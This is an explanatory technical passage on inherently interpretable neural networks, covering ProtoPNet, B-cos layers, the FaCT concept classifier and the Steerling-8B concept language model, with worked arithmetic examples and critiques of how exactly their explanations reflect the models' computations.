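A linear label predictor computes the logit from the similarity scores, so this step can be traced exactly. Tracing the match between prototype and image is less reliable. To show where a match occurred, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. Each cell then covers a square 32 pixels wide, but its score can depend on pixels outside that square, so the highlighted head of the sparrow may not be what produced the score.

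The comparison can also go wrong. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues point out that two patches can be close in the network's activation space without looking alike to a person. They caused errors in ProtoPNet's comparisons with specially crafted noise and with ordinary JPEG compression artefacts, and either could lead to incoherent decisions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite this result and *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that models designed to be interpretable often give unfaithful explanations.

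One remedy for the location problem is to compute each pixel's share of the score instead of enlarging a map. This works only if the network's layers allow that computation. *COMIX* (2025), for example, builds a prototype method on B-cos networks, whose layers allow it.

### Networks that are linear for one input at a time

A computation is dynamic-linear if it equals a matrix times its input, where the matrix may itself depend on the input. ReLU networks without biases are the simplest example. Consider a small one with two inputs:

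h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

logit = h₁ + 5h₂

For the input (3, 4), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the logit is 2. ReLU leaves the first unit's value unchanged and replaces the second with zero, which is the same as multiplying them by 1 and 0. The network therefore computes 2x₁ − x₂ for this input. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 6 and −4, which add up to the logit.

The same rewriting works at any depth. Each ReLU becomes a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and multiplying it with the weight matrices in order gives a single matrix W(x) with

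logits = W(x) x

W(x) stays the same as long as no unit switches on or off, so it is also the gradient of the logits. Multiplying each input by its gradient, a common post-hoc explanation method, gives an exact decomposition of the logits in any bias-free ReLU network.

Most real networks have biases. If h₁ in the example had a bias of 1, the logit would be 3, but the contributions would still be 6 and −4, which add up to 2. The missing 1 comes from the bias. In a deep network, the missing part varies from input to input, because each bias passes through units that are on for some inputs and off for others.

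Removing the biases makes the sum exact, but it doesn't make it informative. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele note in *B-cos Networks* (2022) that the matrix W(x) of a ReLU network is an accurate summary but generally hard for people to interpret. They illustrate one reason with a linear classifier, whose weights mark the boundary between two classes. The weights for "school bus" need not resemble a bus, and they would change if the other class were "taxi" instead of "sailing boat", even with the same photographs of buses.

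### The B-cos layer

The B-cos layer keeps dynamic linearity and changes what the weights learn. An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input, which depends on the angle between them:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

Böhle and colleagues fix the length of w at 1 and raise the size of the cosine to the power B, keeping its sign. One factor of the cosine is already part of w · x, so the unit computes

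output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

without a bias. If B is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of unit length.

Suppose a unit with B = 2 and w = (0.8, 0.6) receives two concept activations, 3 for "wheel" and 4 for "yellow". The dot product is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96 and the output is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.608. Multiplying the weights by the cosine gives 0.768 and 0.576, so the contributions to the output are 0.768 × 3 = 2.304 for "wheel" and 0.576 × 4 = 2.304 for "yellow".

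A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the units' weights, each scaled by its own cosine factor. The output a₂ of the first layer is W₁(x) x, the output of the second is W₂(a₂) a₂, and so on up to the last layer L. Substituting each layer into the next gives

logits = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

W(x) is computed by running the network on the input, fixing every cosine factor at the value it took, and multiplying the resulting layer matrices. Multiplying only the matrices between any two layers gives the linear map from the earlier layer to the later one for that input. The layers need no ReLU between them, because setting B above 1 already makes them nonlinear.

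The cosine factor also keeps a unit's output from exceeding the length of its input, and the output reaches that maximum only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. At an angle of 60 degrees, a linear unit with weights of unit length produces half the maximum, and a B-cos unit with B = 2 produces a quarter. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large logit for the correct class. The network can produce a large logit only if its weights line up with patterns in the images of that class, an effect they call alignment pressure. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, the best weights for a linear unit changed when the non-target cluster changed, but the best weights for a B-cos unit with a large B pointed towards the target cluster in both versions of the problem.

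ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but their weights for a given input do not generally measure alignment with that input. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos design to networks that process graphs, identifies the same difference between B-cos and ReLU networks. In a B-cos image classifier, the row of W(x) for a class can be drawn in colour and resembles the object in the photograph.

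The drawing depends on a change to the image format. With the usual red, green and blue values, a black pixel is all zeros and cannot contribute to a logit. Böhle and colleagues therefore add three channels for 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, so that dark and bright pixels have equal weight and the direction of a pixel's vector identifies its colour.

### Fitting B-cos layers into standard networks

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) show in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that most parts of modern networks other than the weight matrices are dynamic-linear too. An attention layer, which mixes information between positions in a transformer, computes a table of mixing weights from its input and then multiplies the input by that table and a fixed matrix. Normalisation layers divide activations by their standard deviation, which one can treat as another input-dependent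 factor.

Normalisation layers usually add a learned offset, however, and BatchNorm also subtracts a running average from earlier training data. Both act as biases, so Böhle and colleagues remove them. They tested the effect of leaving them in on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In a network with BatchNorm, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits, so an explanation without them would have omitted most of the reason for the prediction. With LayerNorm, another kind of normalisation, the biases were not decisive.

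Böhle and colleagues leave one offset in place in vision transformers, the positional embedding, which is a vector added to each image patch to encode its position. Positional embeddings contribute to the logits but belong to no pixel, so the pixel contributions don't sum exactly to the logits. Böhle and colleagues report that the embeddings did not harm the explanations in practice, and leave a design without them to future work.

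Some networks learned to reintroduce a bias. A ResNet-18 used the edges of the image, which are present in every photograph, to add a large positive amount to the logits of all classes, then used features of the object to subtract from the wrong ones. The contribution maps correctly showed bright image borders, but these did not explain why the network chose one class over another. Subtracting the average explanation over all classes removed the borders from the maps. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that the optimal logit for a wrong class is zero, and the maps then concentrated on the object.

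On ImageNet, B-cos versions of standard convolutional networks were 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate than the conventional versions with a standard training schedule. The B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9%, a loss of 0.2 points, and the B-cos DenseNet-121 lost 0.8. With a longer schedule, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 79.5%, but its gap widened to 1.4 points, and one newer architecture lost 5.0. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, while larger ones nearly matched their conventional counterparts.

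To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to each class's logit fell on that class's image. A uniform map would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's own contribution maps scored 90.2%. The post-hoc method Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a conventional ResNet-50. This location test can penalise a faithful map, because a network may draw a little evidence for one class from another class's image.

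### FaCT: putting concepts between B-cos layers

A B-cos network divides its logits among pixels, so its maps don't show which concepts led to a decision. FaCT, a classifier by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, uses the same algebra to divide the logits among concepts. Building it takes three steps.

They freeze the weights of a B-cos network trained to classify ImageNet, then train a top-k sparse autoencoder on the activations of a chosen layer. They sample the training vectors from positions across the ImageNet training images, and positions that contribute more to the predicted logit are more likely to be sampled. The dictionary is therefore fitted mainly to the parts of an image that matter for the prediction. They then insert the autoencoder at the chosen layer and pass only its reconstruction to the layers above.

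Let zₚₖ be the activation of concept k at grid position p, and vₖ its direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction at position p is

x̂ₚ = zₚ₁v₁ + zₚ₂v₂ + …

The layers above are dynamic-linear, so the logit for a class is the sum over positions of gₚ · x̂ₚ, where gₚ contains the input-dependent weights that connect position p to that class. Substituting the reconstruction and collecting the terms for each concept gives

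contribution of concept k = sum over positions of zₚₖ × (gₚ · vₖ)

logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts

Suppose "wheel" is active at two positions on the school bus. At the front wheel, its activation is 3 and gₚ · vₖ is 0.4. At the rear wheel, its activation is 2 and gₚ · vₖ is 0.1. The contribution of "wheel" to the school-bus logit is (3 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.1) = 1.4. The weights gₚ differ between classes, so the same activations contribute a different amount to the "minivan" logit.

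The link from the pixels to a concept works the same way. The encoder computes each activation as the dot product of a weight vector and the layer's activation at that position, and keeps it or sets it to zero. Either result is dynamic-linear, since it multiplies the value by 1 or 0. The layers below are dynamic-linear as well, so

concept activation = sum of the pixel contributions

where the concept activation is the total over all positions. This replaces ProtoPNet's enlarged grid with an amount for each pixel. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also derive a map for a concept's contribution to a particular logit, which weights each position by how much the class used it. In their experiments, the two maps looked so similar that they show only the activation map.

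With autoencoders at two layers, the method can split the activation of a late concept, instead of the logit, into contributions from early concepts. In one example, an early "curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of a late "wheel" concept. The derivation requires both autoencoders to be in the network at once, so the late concepts receive activations that have already passed through the early autoencoder. This network therefore differs from one with only the late autoencoder.

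### Biases and reconstruction error

FaCT's sums are exact only because every part of the network lacks biases. A bias in the encoder or below it would add to the concept activations an amount that doesn't come from any pixel, and one in the decoder or the layers above would add to the logit an amount that doesn't come from any concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore drop the autoencoder's usual offset b, along with any other centring of the data. In their vision transformer, the positional embeddings should still leave the pixel sums slightly incomplete. They don't affect how the logit is split among concepts, because they enter the network well below the autoencoder.

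Activations in a trained network have an average far from zero, which the offset normally accounts for. Without an offset, the dictionary has to represent that average with ordinary entries. Some training runs produced "always-active" concepts, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues define as concepts active on more than 60% of the activation vectors, and a few concepts in the early layers were active in every image. They suspect that these concepts represent the average. Deleting only a few of them made accuracy collapse. The offset is thus still present to some extent, but as a concept in the explanation. This is better than leaving its contribution unreported, but a reader who sees such a concept near the top of the list learns little about the photograph. When several runs were similarly accurate, the researchers chose one with fewer always-active concepts and fewer that never activated.

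The autoencoder's reconstruction error does not appear in the sum either. Suppose the upper layers had continued to receive the original activation x. Since x is the reconstruction plus an error, the logit would be

logit = sum of the concept contributions + sum over positions of gₚ · (xₚ − x̂ₚ)

and the last term would be a residual. FaCT has no residual because the upper layers never receive the error. Whatever information it contained is lost to the classifier, and the loss appears as lower accuracy or changed predictions instead of as an unexplained part of the logit.

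### Set-up and running costs

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT on three B-cos networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers. Their final dictionaries had these sizes:

| Network | Layer | Concepts | Active per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Block 4 of 4 | 16,384 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Block 3 of 4 | 16,384 | 32 |
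| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Block 2 of 4 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Vision transformer | Block 10 of 10 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Vision transformer | Block 9 of 10 | 16,384 | 32 |
| Vision transformer | Block 8 of 10 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Vision transformer | Block 4 of 10 | 16,384 | 64 |

The limit in the last column applies to each position, so with a 7 × 7 grid and 16 active concepts per position, up to 784 different concepts can contribute to one prediction. Earlier layers have finer grids, so their maximum is higher. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts active per image, and early layers needed more of them to reach the same accuracy. Far fewer concepts account for 80% of the positive contributions to a logit. A list short enough to read still covers only part of the exact sum, so it should include the combined contribution of the omitted concepts as a remainder.

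The loss of less than three percentage points on ImageNet is relative to the B-cos network. For someone starting from a conventional network, the total loss also includes any accuracy lost in converting it to B-cos. On the photographs of 200 bird species from the previous section, a B-cos ResNet-34 with dictionaries of 1,024 or 2,048 concepts lost less than one percentage point when the autoencoder was in either of the last two blocks.

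Adding an autoencoder slows the model only slightly. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as a plain B-cos network and between 108 and 112 seconds with an autoencoder, a difference of less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

### A basketball image misread as volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use FaCT to examine why their DenseNet-121 model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". Pixel maps for the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits did not clearly explain the confusion. They decomposed both logits into concepts from the last block and selected six from the twelve largest contributors to each. Four contributed to both logits, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs. The fifth contributed only to "volleyball" and the sixth only to "basketball".

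The comparison is possible because all classes share one dictionary. CRAFT, a post-hoc method that extracts a separate set of concepts for each class, also produced recognisable concepts for this photograph. But it extracted what looks like the same "floor" concept separately for each of the two sports and did not link the two versions.

Both sports scored highly because the shared concepts, a ball and jerseys, are evidence for either. Explaining why "volleyball" came first requires subtracting each concept's contribution to "basketball" from its contribution to "volleyball", as with a linear label predictor.

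The percentages in the example can't be subtracted this way, because each is a concept's share of all positive contributions to one logit, and the two logits have different totals. Such a percentage also differs from the concept's share of the logit itself. If the positive contributions sum to 12 and the negative ones to −2, the logit is 10, and a contribution of 0.5 is 4.2% of the positive total but 5% of the logit. A useful report would therefore give the raw contributions alongside any percentages.

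The concepts' names are also open to question. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method that matches each concept with common English words, then took the best of its three suggestions. "Balls" and "jerseys" agreed with their own reading, but the best suggestion was "rugby" for the person in a sports shirt and "flexible" for the limbs.

### What the exact sum guarantees

By design, FaCT meets two of the five conditions of Madsen and colleagues: its concepts take part in computing the logit, and they account for all of it. But scores that add up exactly to the logit don't ensure agreement, which requires a concept's score to predict the effect of an edit. The B-cos unit from earlier shows this. It received 3 for "wheel" and 4 for "yellow", and its output was 4.608.

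| | Wheel | Yellow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.304 | 2.304 | 4.608 |
| Gradient × activation | 2.949 | 1.659 | 4.608 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 3.168 | 2.688 | 5.856 |

The B-cos contributions of "wheel" and "yellow" are equal, but removing "wheel" lowers the output more. Both removals lower the output by more than the concept's contribution, because the contributions are calculated with the cosine factor fixed, while setting an activation to zero also turns the input vector away from the weights and reduces that factor.

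Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives a different split with the same sum. The sum is the same because doubling every activation doubles the unit's output, and for any differentiable function that scales this way, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the output. Two methods can therefore both decompose the same output completely and disagree about which concept counted more. In this example, the gradient at least ranks the concepts in the same order as their effects.

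For a whole network, the size of the disagreement has to be measured by experiment. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance and found that FaCT's contributions gave a better order than the other estimates they tested. This doesn't show that each contribution equals the effect of removing that concept.

Inserting a bias-free autoencoder into a bias-free ReLU network would divide each logit exactly among concepts, as in a B-cos network. The ReLU network's weights would also predict the effects of small edits better, because they equal the gradient until some unit switches on or off. In the B-cos unit, raising "wheel" from 3 to 3.1 increases the output by 0.098, whereas its weight of 0.768 predicts 0.077. For large edits, the predictions can be wrong in both networks. In the ReLU example with inputs 3 and 4, the second input contributed −4, so removing it should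 raise the logit from 2 to 6. But the removal also switches on the second unit, and the logit rises to 21.

B-cos adds weights that people can read. Böhle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying B in an otherwise identical network. With B = 1, the network was piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, and its sums were just as exact. However, its maps were harder to recognise and placed much less of the contribution on the right image in the grid test. Larger values of B improved the maps but slightly reduced accuracy, from 93.5% with B = 1 to 92.4% with B = 2.5. Without biases, B-cos networks also perform better than conventional ones. A conventional ResNet-50 trained without biases reached about 73.5% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the B-cos version.

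These results concern maps over pixels, so they support FaCT's link from image to concept more directly than its link from concept to logit. They also don't show that each of the autoencoder's concepts has a single recognisable meaning, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some don't. The researchers suggest training the whole network from scratch to favour interpretable concepts.

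FaCT's explanations are built in, but they describe a different classifier from a conventional ResNet-50. FaCT replaces the layers and trains a new network, then discards everything the dictionary can't reconstruct, without retraining the layers above to compensate. An engineer who wants to know why a conventional classifier already in use mislabelled a photograph can't learn it from a FaCT model, which may not even make the same mistake. The small difference in accuracy doesn't show how often the models agree, since two classifiers can be equally accurate and fail on different images. Even with the B-cos network fixed, changing the autoencoder's dictionary size or k produces a slightly different classifier, with its own concepts and its own exact sum.

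## Building concepts into a language model

An ImageNet classifier makes one choice among 1,000 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens each time it writes one, so even a short paragraph needs a hundred or more explanations. The concepts are also harder to list. Radiologists could name ten features of an arthritic knee, but nobody has a ready list of concepts for text in general, which would have to cover tone and purpose as well as subject.

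One way to avoid this is to narrow the task. For *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had ChatGPT supply concepts for particular datasets of reviews and news articles. For one news dataset, these were categories such as sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model trained on web text, code and mathematics. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a library of 33,732 concepts.

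Guide Labs, which sells access to Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, measured the results below itself. It has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can check these results.

### A concept library made from text

Madsen and colleagues built the library, which they call Atlas, from a sample of 6.6 million documents. They split these into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, tagged each chunk with words for its topic, purpose and tone. For a passage about finding rare Pokémon, the tags included "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

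To turn tags into concepts, the researchers represented each distinct tag as a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, and Mistral wrote a label and a one-sentence description for each of the others. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained. They then added just over 100 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment.

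Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict concepts directly from text and used it to label the full training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B learned from these labels, which are noisy. Mistral, now used as a judge, rated how strongly each tag or concept was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's predictions 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, although their scale describes it as a tangential connection. People who rated small samples of the tags and derived concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, so Mistral was not simply overrating its own output.

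They also tested the labels on people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different labels fitted the words. Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people and 2.72 or less for labels borrowed from similar concepts. This is good evidence that the labels describe the text, but it isn't evidence about the variables inside Steerling-8B, because the library was made before the model.

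### Splitting a token's logit

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over repeated passes, in any order. At each position, the transformer (the stack of layers that makes up most of the model) produces a final activation vector h, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model computes the logit of each token y by multiplying h by that token's weight vector:

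logit of y = h · W_y

In Steerling-8B, a concept module sits between the transformer and this linear output layer. Two small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. One covers the 33,732 "known" concepts from the library. The other covers 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels to represent what the library misses. Each concept also has a learned direction, Kᵢ for a known concept and Uⱼ for an unknown one. The module keeps the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones, and computes

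known part k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

unknown part û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

residual ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum of the three parts. Since it is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

A single known concept contributes kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y).

Suppose the hidden state h has only two entries, (1.5, 0.6), and the model is scoring the token "bus", whose weight vector is (2, 1).

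| Part | Activation | Direction | Direction · W | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: public transport | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Known: schooling | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.4, 1) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | (0.25, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logit | | | | 3.6 |

The total equals h · W, which is 1.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6.

To explain a longer stretch of output, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions to the tokens the model produced in that stretch, then rank the concepts by their totals. As with image classes, a concept that raised the logits of all 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary equally would rank high without changing which words the model chose.

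### Losses that keep the parts apart

The split would be exact for any directions and activations, so the parts have to get their meaning from training. The main loss trains the model to predict masked tokens. Three other losses, each with its own weight, apply to the concept module.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, without saying where, so Madsen and colleagues combine the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into one probability:

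P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One strong activation is enough to satisfy the label, even if it is on the wrong word.

The reconstruction loss applies to the unknown part, û. It is the squared distance between û and what remains of h after subtracting the known part computed from the correct labels. Training therefore fits the unknown concepts to the part of h that the labels don't account for, and little should remain for the residual.

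The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating what the known part represents. It penalises the squared covariance between each entry of k̂ and each entry of û, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together across a batch of tokens. Covariance detects only linear relationships, so an unknown concept can still depend on a known one nonlinearly.

Madsen and colleagues also applied dropout to the residual, setting randomly chosen values to zero during training. The rate was 10% during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% during mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens. To limit leakage, they replaced the predicted known part with the one computed from the labels every time at the start, half the time later in pretraining and never by the end of mid-training. At that point the model has to work with its own predictions, as it will in use, but leakage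 becomes possible again, as in Koh and colleagues' joint training.

### How much of the logit the concepts cover

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

concept share = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

averaged over predictions on held-out text. In the "bus" example, the share is (2.3 + 0.9) / 3.6, or 89%. They report it for three stages of training, along with three other measures:

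| | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concepts and their top tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept share counts known and unknown concepts together. Unknown concepts have no description from the library, so a share of 0.876 doesn't show how much of a typical prediction comes from concepts with descriptions. Known concepts supply 64% of the "bus" logit, but the concept share would be the same if unknown concepts supplied nearly all of it.

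The absolute values in the formula can also overstate the concepts' contribution. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −4 and the residual 1, the concept share is 90%, even though the residual is half of the logit, which is only 2.

The concept loss looks low mainly because it averages over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any one chunk. The annotating model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in held-out text. This roughly means that, 96% of the time, a passage with a given concept scores higher for that concept than a passage without it.

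For the last row of the table, Madsen and colleagues passed a concept's direction through the output layer and listed the tokens whose logits it raised most. Mistral then rated how well these tokens represented the concept's label. A score near 3.8 is slightly below "mostly represent the concept with minor noise". Their claim that no loss directly trained for this match holds for the first score, but during mid-training they added a loss that rewards the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when its direction is injected.

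### Do the concepts affect the output?

In a LessWrong forum post, *Steerling-8B*, a reader objects that the concept loss, which trains activations to match labelled concepts, could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The reader calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool meant to inspect it.

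In a strict bottleneck, all information reaches the output through the concepts, so they cannot go unused. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes such a design, in which the output layer receives only k̂ + û. The later design adds the residual, which weakens this guarantee considerably. Because the residual is whatever k̂ and û miss, the three parts always sum to h, so the output layer receives exactly the vector it would receive in a model with no concept module.

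In the "bus" example, setting "public transport" to zero and recomputing the residual raises the residual's contribution from 0.4 to 2.4, so the logit stays at 3.6. Replacing all the concept directions with random ones after training and recomputing the residual would change the explanations but not the text the model generates.

If the residual is held fixed instead, removing "public transport" lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, as its contribution predicts. The concept scores therefore meet agreement for this kind of edit. But in any language model with a linear output layer, the effect of subtracting any vector from the final hidden state can be predicted just as accurately. Of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions, nativeness is most at risk, because it requires the concept's variable to take part in computing the logit.

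Dropout makes the model rely partly on the concepts during training, because it has to make up for the missing parts of the residual. Deleting the residual from the trained model tests this reliance directly, since it turns the model into a strict bottleneck. Guide Labs reports that the deletion had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. On those tasks, at least, the known and unknown concepts carry most of the information the model needs. Madsen and colleagues, however, kept the residual because the version without it was noticeably less capable when they compared designs on models with about 1 billion parameters.

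Even if the model performed well without the residual, that would not show that the known concepts matter. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture whatever the known ones miss, so the output could depend mostly on the unknown concepts. A stronger test would delete the residual, then remove known concepts one at a time and measure the effects.

The objection also applies to interpretation, the condition that a description must fit its variable. The concept loss trains an activation to detect a labelled topic, but the activation may also carry other information, and the concept's direction may not promote the words its label suggests.

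### Steering the model with its concepts

Steering means changing a model's internal activations to influence what it writes. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's direction and add it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes a prompt that begins a list of things to know "before you start". Without steering, the model continues with advice on installing computer games on a Mac. Injecting a concept changes the list's subject. Nguyen tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and used Mistral to judge the outputs. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

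Madsen and colleagues compared steering against putting the concept's label and description in the prompt. They used 72 randomly chosen concepts and scored both concept expression and text quality from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained model | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
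| Prompting, pretrained model | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, pretrained model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, mid-trained model | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was slightly below prompting's score on the earlier model. Prompting is also far easier to use.

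In the pretrained model, the module often failed to detect less common concepts. For roughly a third of them, the concept's activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers injected its direction into the transformer. The injections also failed the condition of validity, because the model had never encountered such injections before.

Madsen and colleagues addressed this by adding four short phases of steering practice to mid-training, using text with concept labels for individual tokens. One loss rewarded the module for detecting the injected concept, and another rewarded words characteristic of that concept. Between two otherwise identical runs, the practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the text, and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged.

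Suppressing a concept needs a further adjustment, because subtracting the direction's effect from every logit also raises the logits that the direction lowers. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the positive effects. They combine this with a negative injection into the transformer, so the total change no longer equals the concept's contribution in the decomposition.

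Successful steering does little to answer the forum objection, because researchers also steer ordinary language models, using directions they extract after training. An injection into the transformer changes h itself, so it can alter the text even if the model's normal predictions don't depend on the concept module.

### What the concept module costs

The two small networks and the concept directions make up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. To test whether the module slows learning, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models with and without it at four compute budgets. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the lowest loss, then fitted a curve for how that loss falls as compute grows.

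According to the fitted curves, ten times more compute lowers the loss of the left-to-right models by 13% without the module and 15% with it, and the loss of the diffusion models by 11% without it and 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues warn against concluding from this that models with concepts improve faster, because the library has the same size in every model. It accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and handicaps it. Larger models catch up as the library's share shrinks.

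The compute budgets of the plain models and the models with concepts overlap by only a factor of ten, although the experiments are described as spanning three orders of magnitude. Budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the plain models and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for those with concepts. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no plain counterpart. The experiments support the claim that the penalty doesn't grow within the tested range, but they can't show how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

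A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. On average, the model gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted.

All four measures from the coverage table improved with compute in the small models. Extrapolation to the full model worked well for three of them. The fourth, the independence loss, was about 1.55 in the mid-trained model. This is better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit based on both model size and training data. The second fit matched the small models more closely. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that concept detection stayed about equally accurate across model sizes.

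Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B on standard benchmarks with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more training compute. The base models' scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned models' scores are averages over six, some of which are different.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
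| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base Steerling-8B model scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, a result Madsen and colleagues call competitive. It scores higher than two older models but 8 to 16 points lower than the other four. After instruction tuning, it scores 18 to 22 points lower than LLaMA3, LLaDA and OLMo 2. Differences in training data and compute could explain much of this. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to choices such as including too little mathematics and code in the pretraining data and using a schedule that masked too much of the text. Measuring how much the concepts lower the scores would require a plain model trained on the same data with the same schedule.

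### What happens before the concept module

As in Koh and colleagues' models, the exact trace starts at the concept activations, so it doesn't show how the network computed them. Nearly all of Steerling-8B's computation happens before that point, including any reasoning or recall of facts.

Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to connect the prompt to the output. This method moves a token's representation step by step from the mask to the actual token and averages the gradients of the logit along the way. Ismail and colleagues also apply it to concept activations. The method estimates importance, and the impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. Starting from the mask has an advantage over starting from the usual zero vector, because the mask appears in diffusion training. The intermediate steps are blends of the mask and the token, which do not appear in training.

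Generating text also hides some of a concept's influence. If the concept "public transport" leads the model to write "bus", that word becomes part of the context for everything written afterwards. The concept then affects later words through the transformer, and the decomposition of those words may attribute this effect to other concepts.

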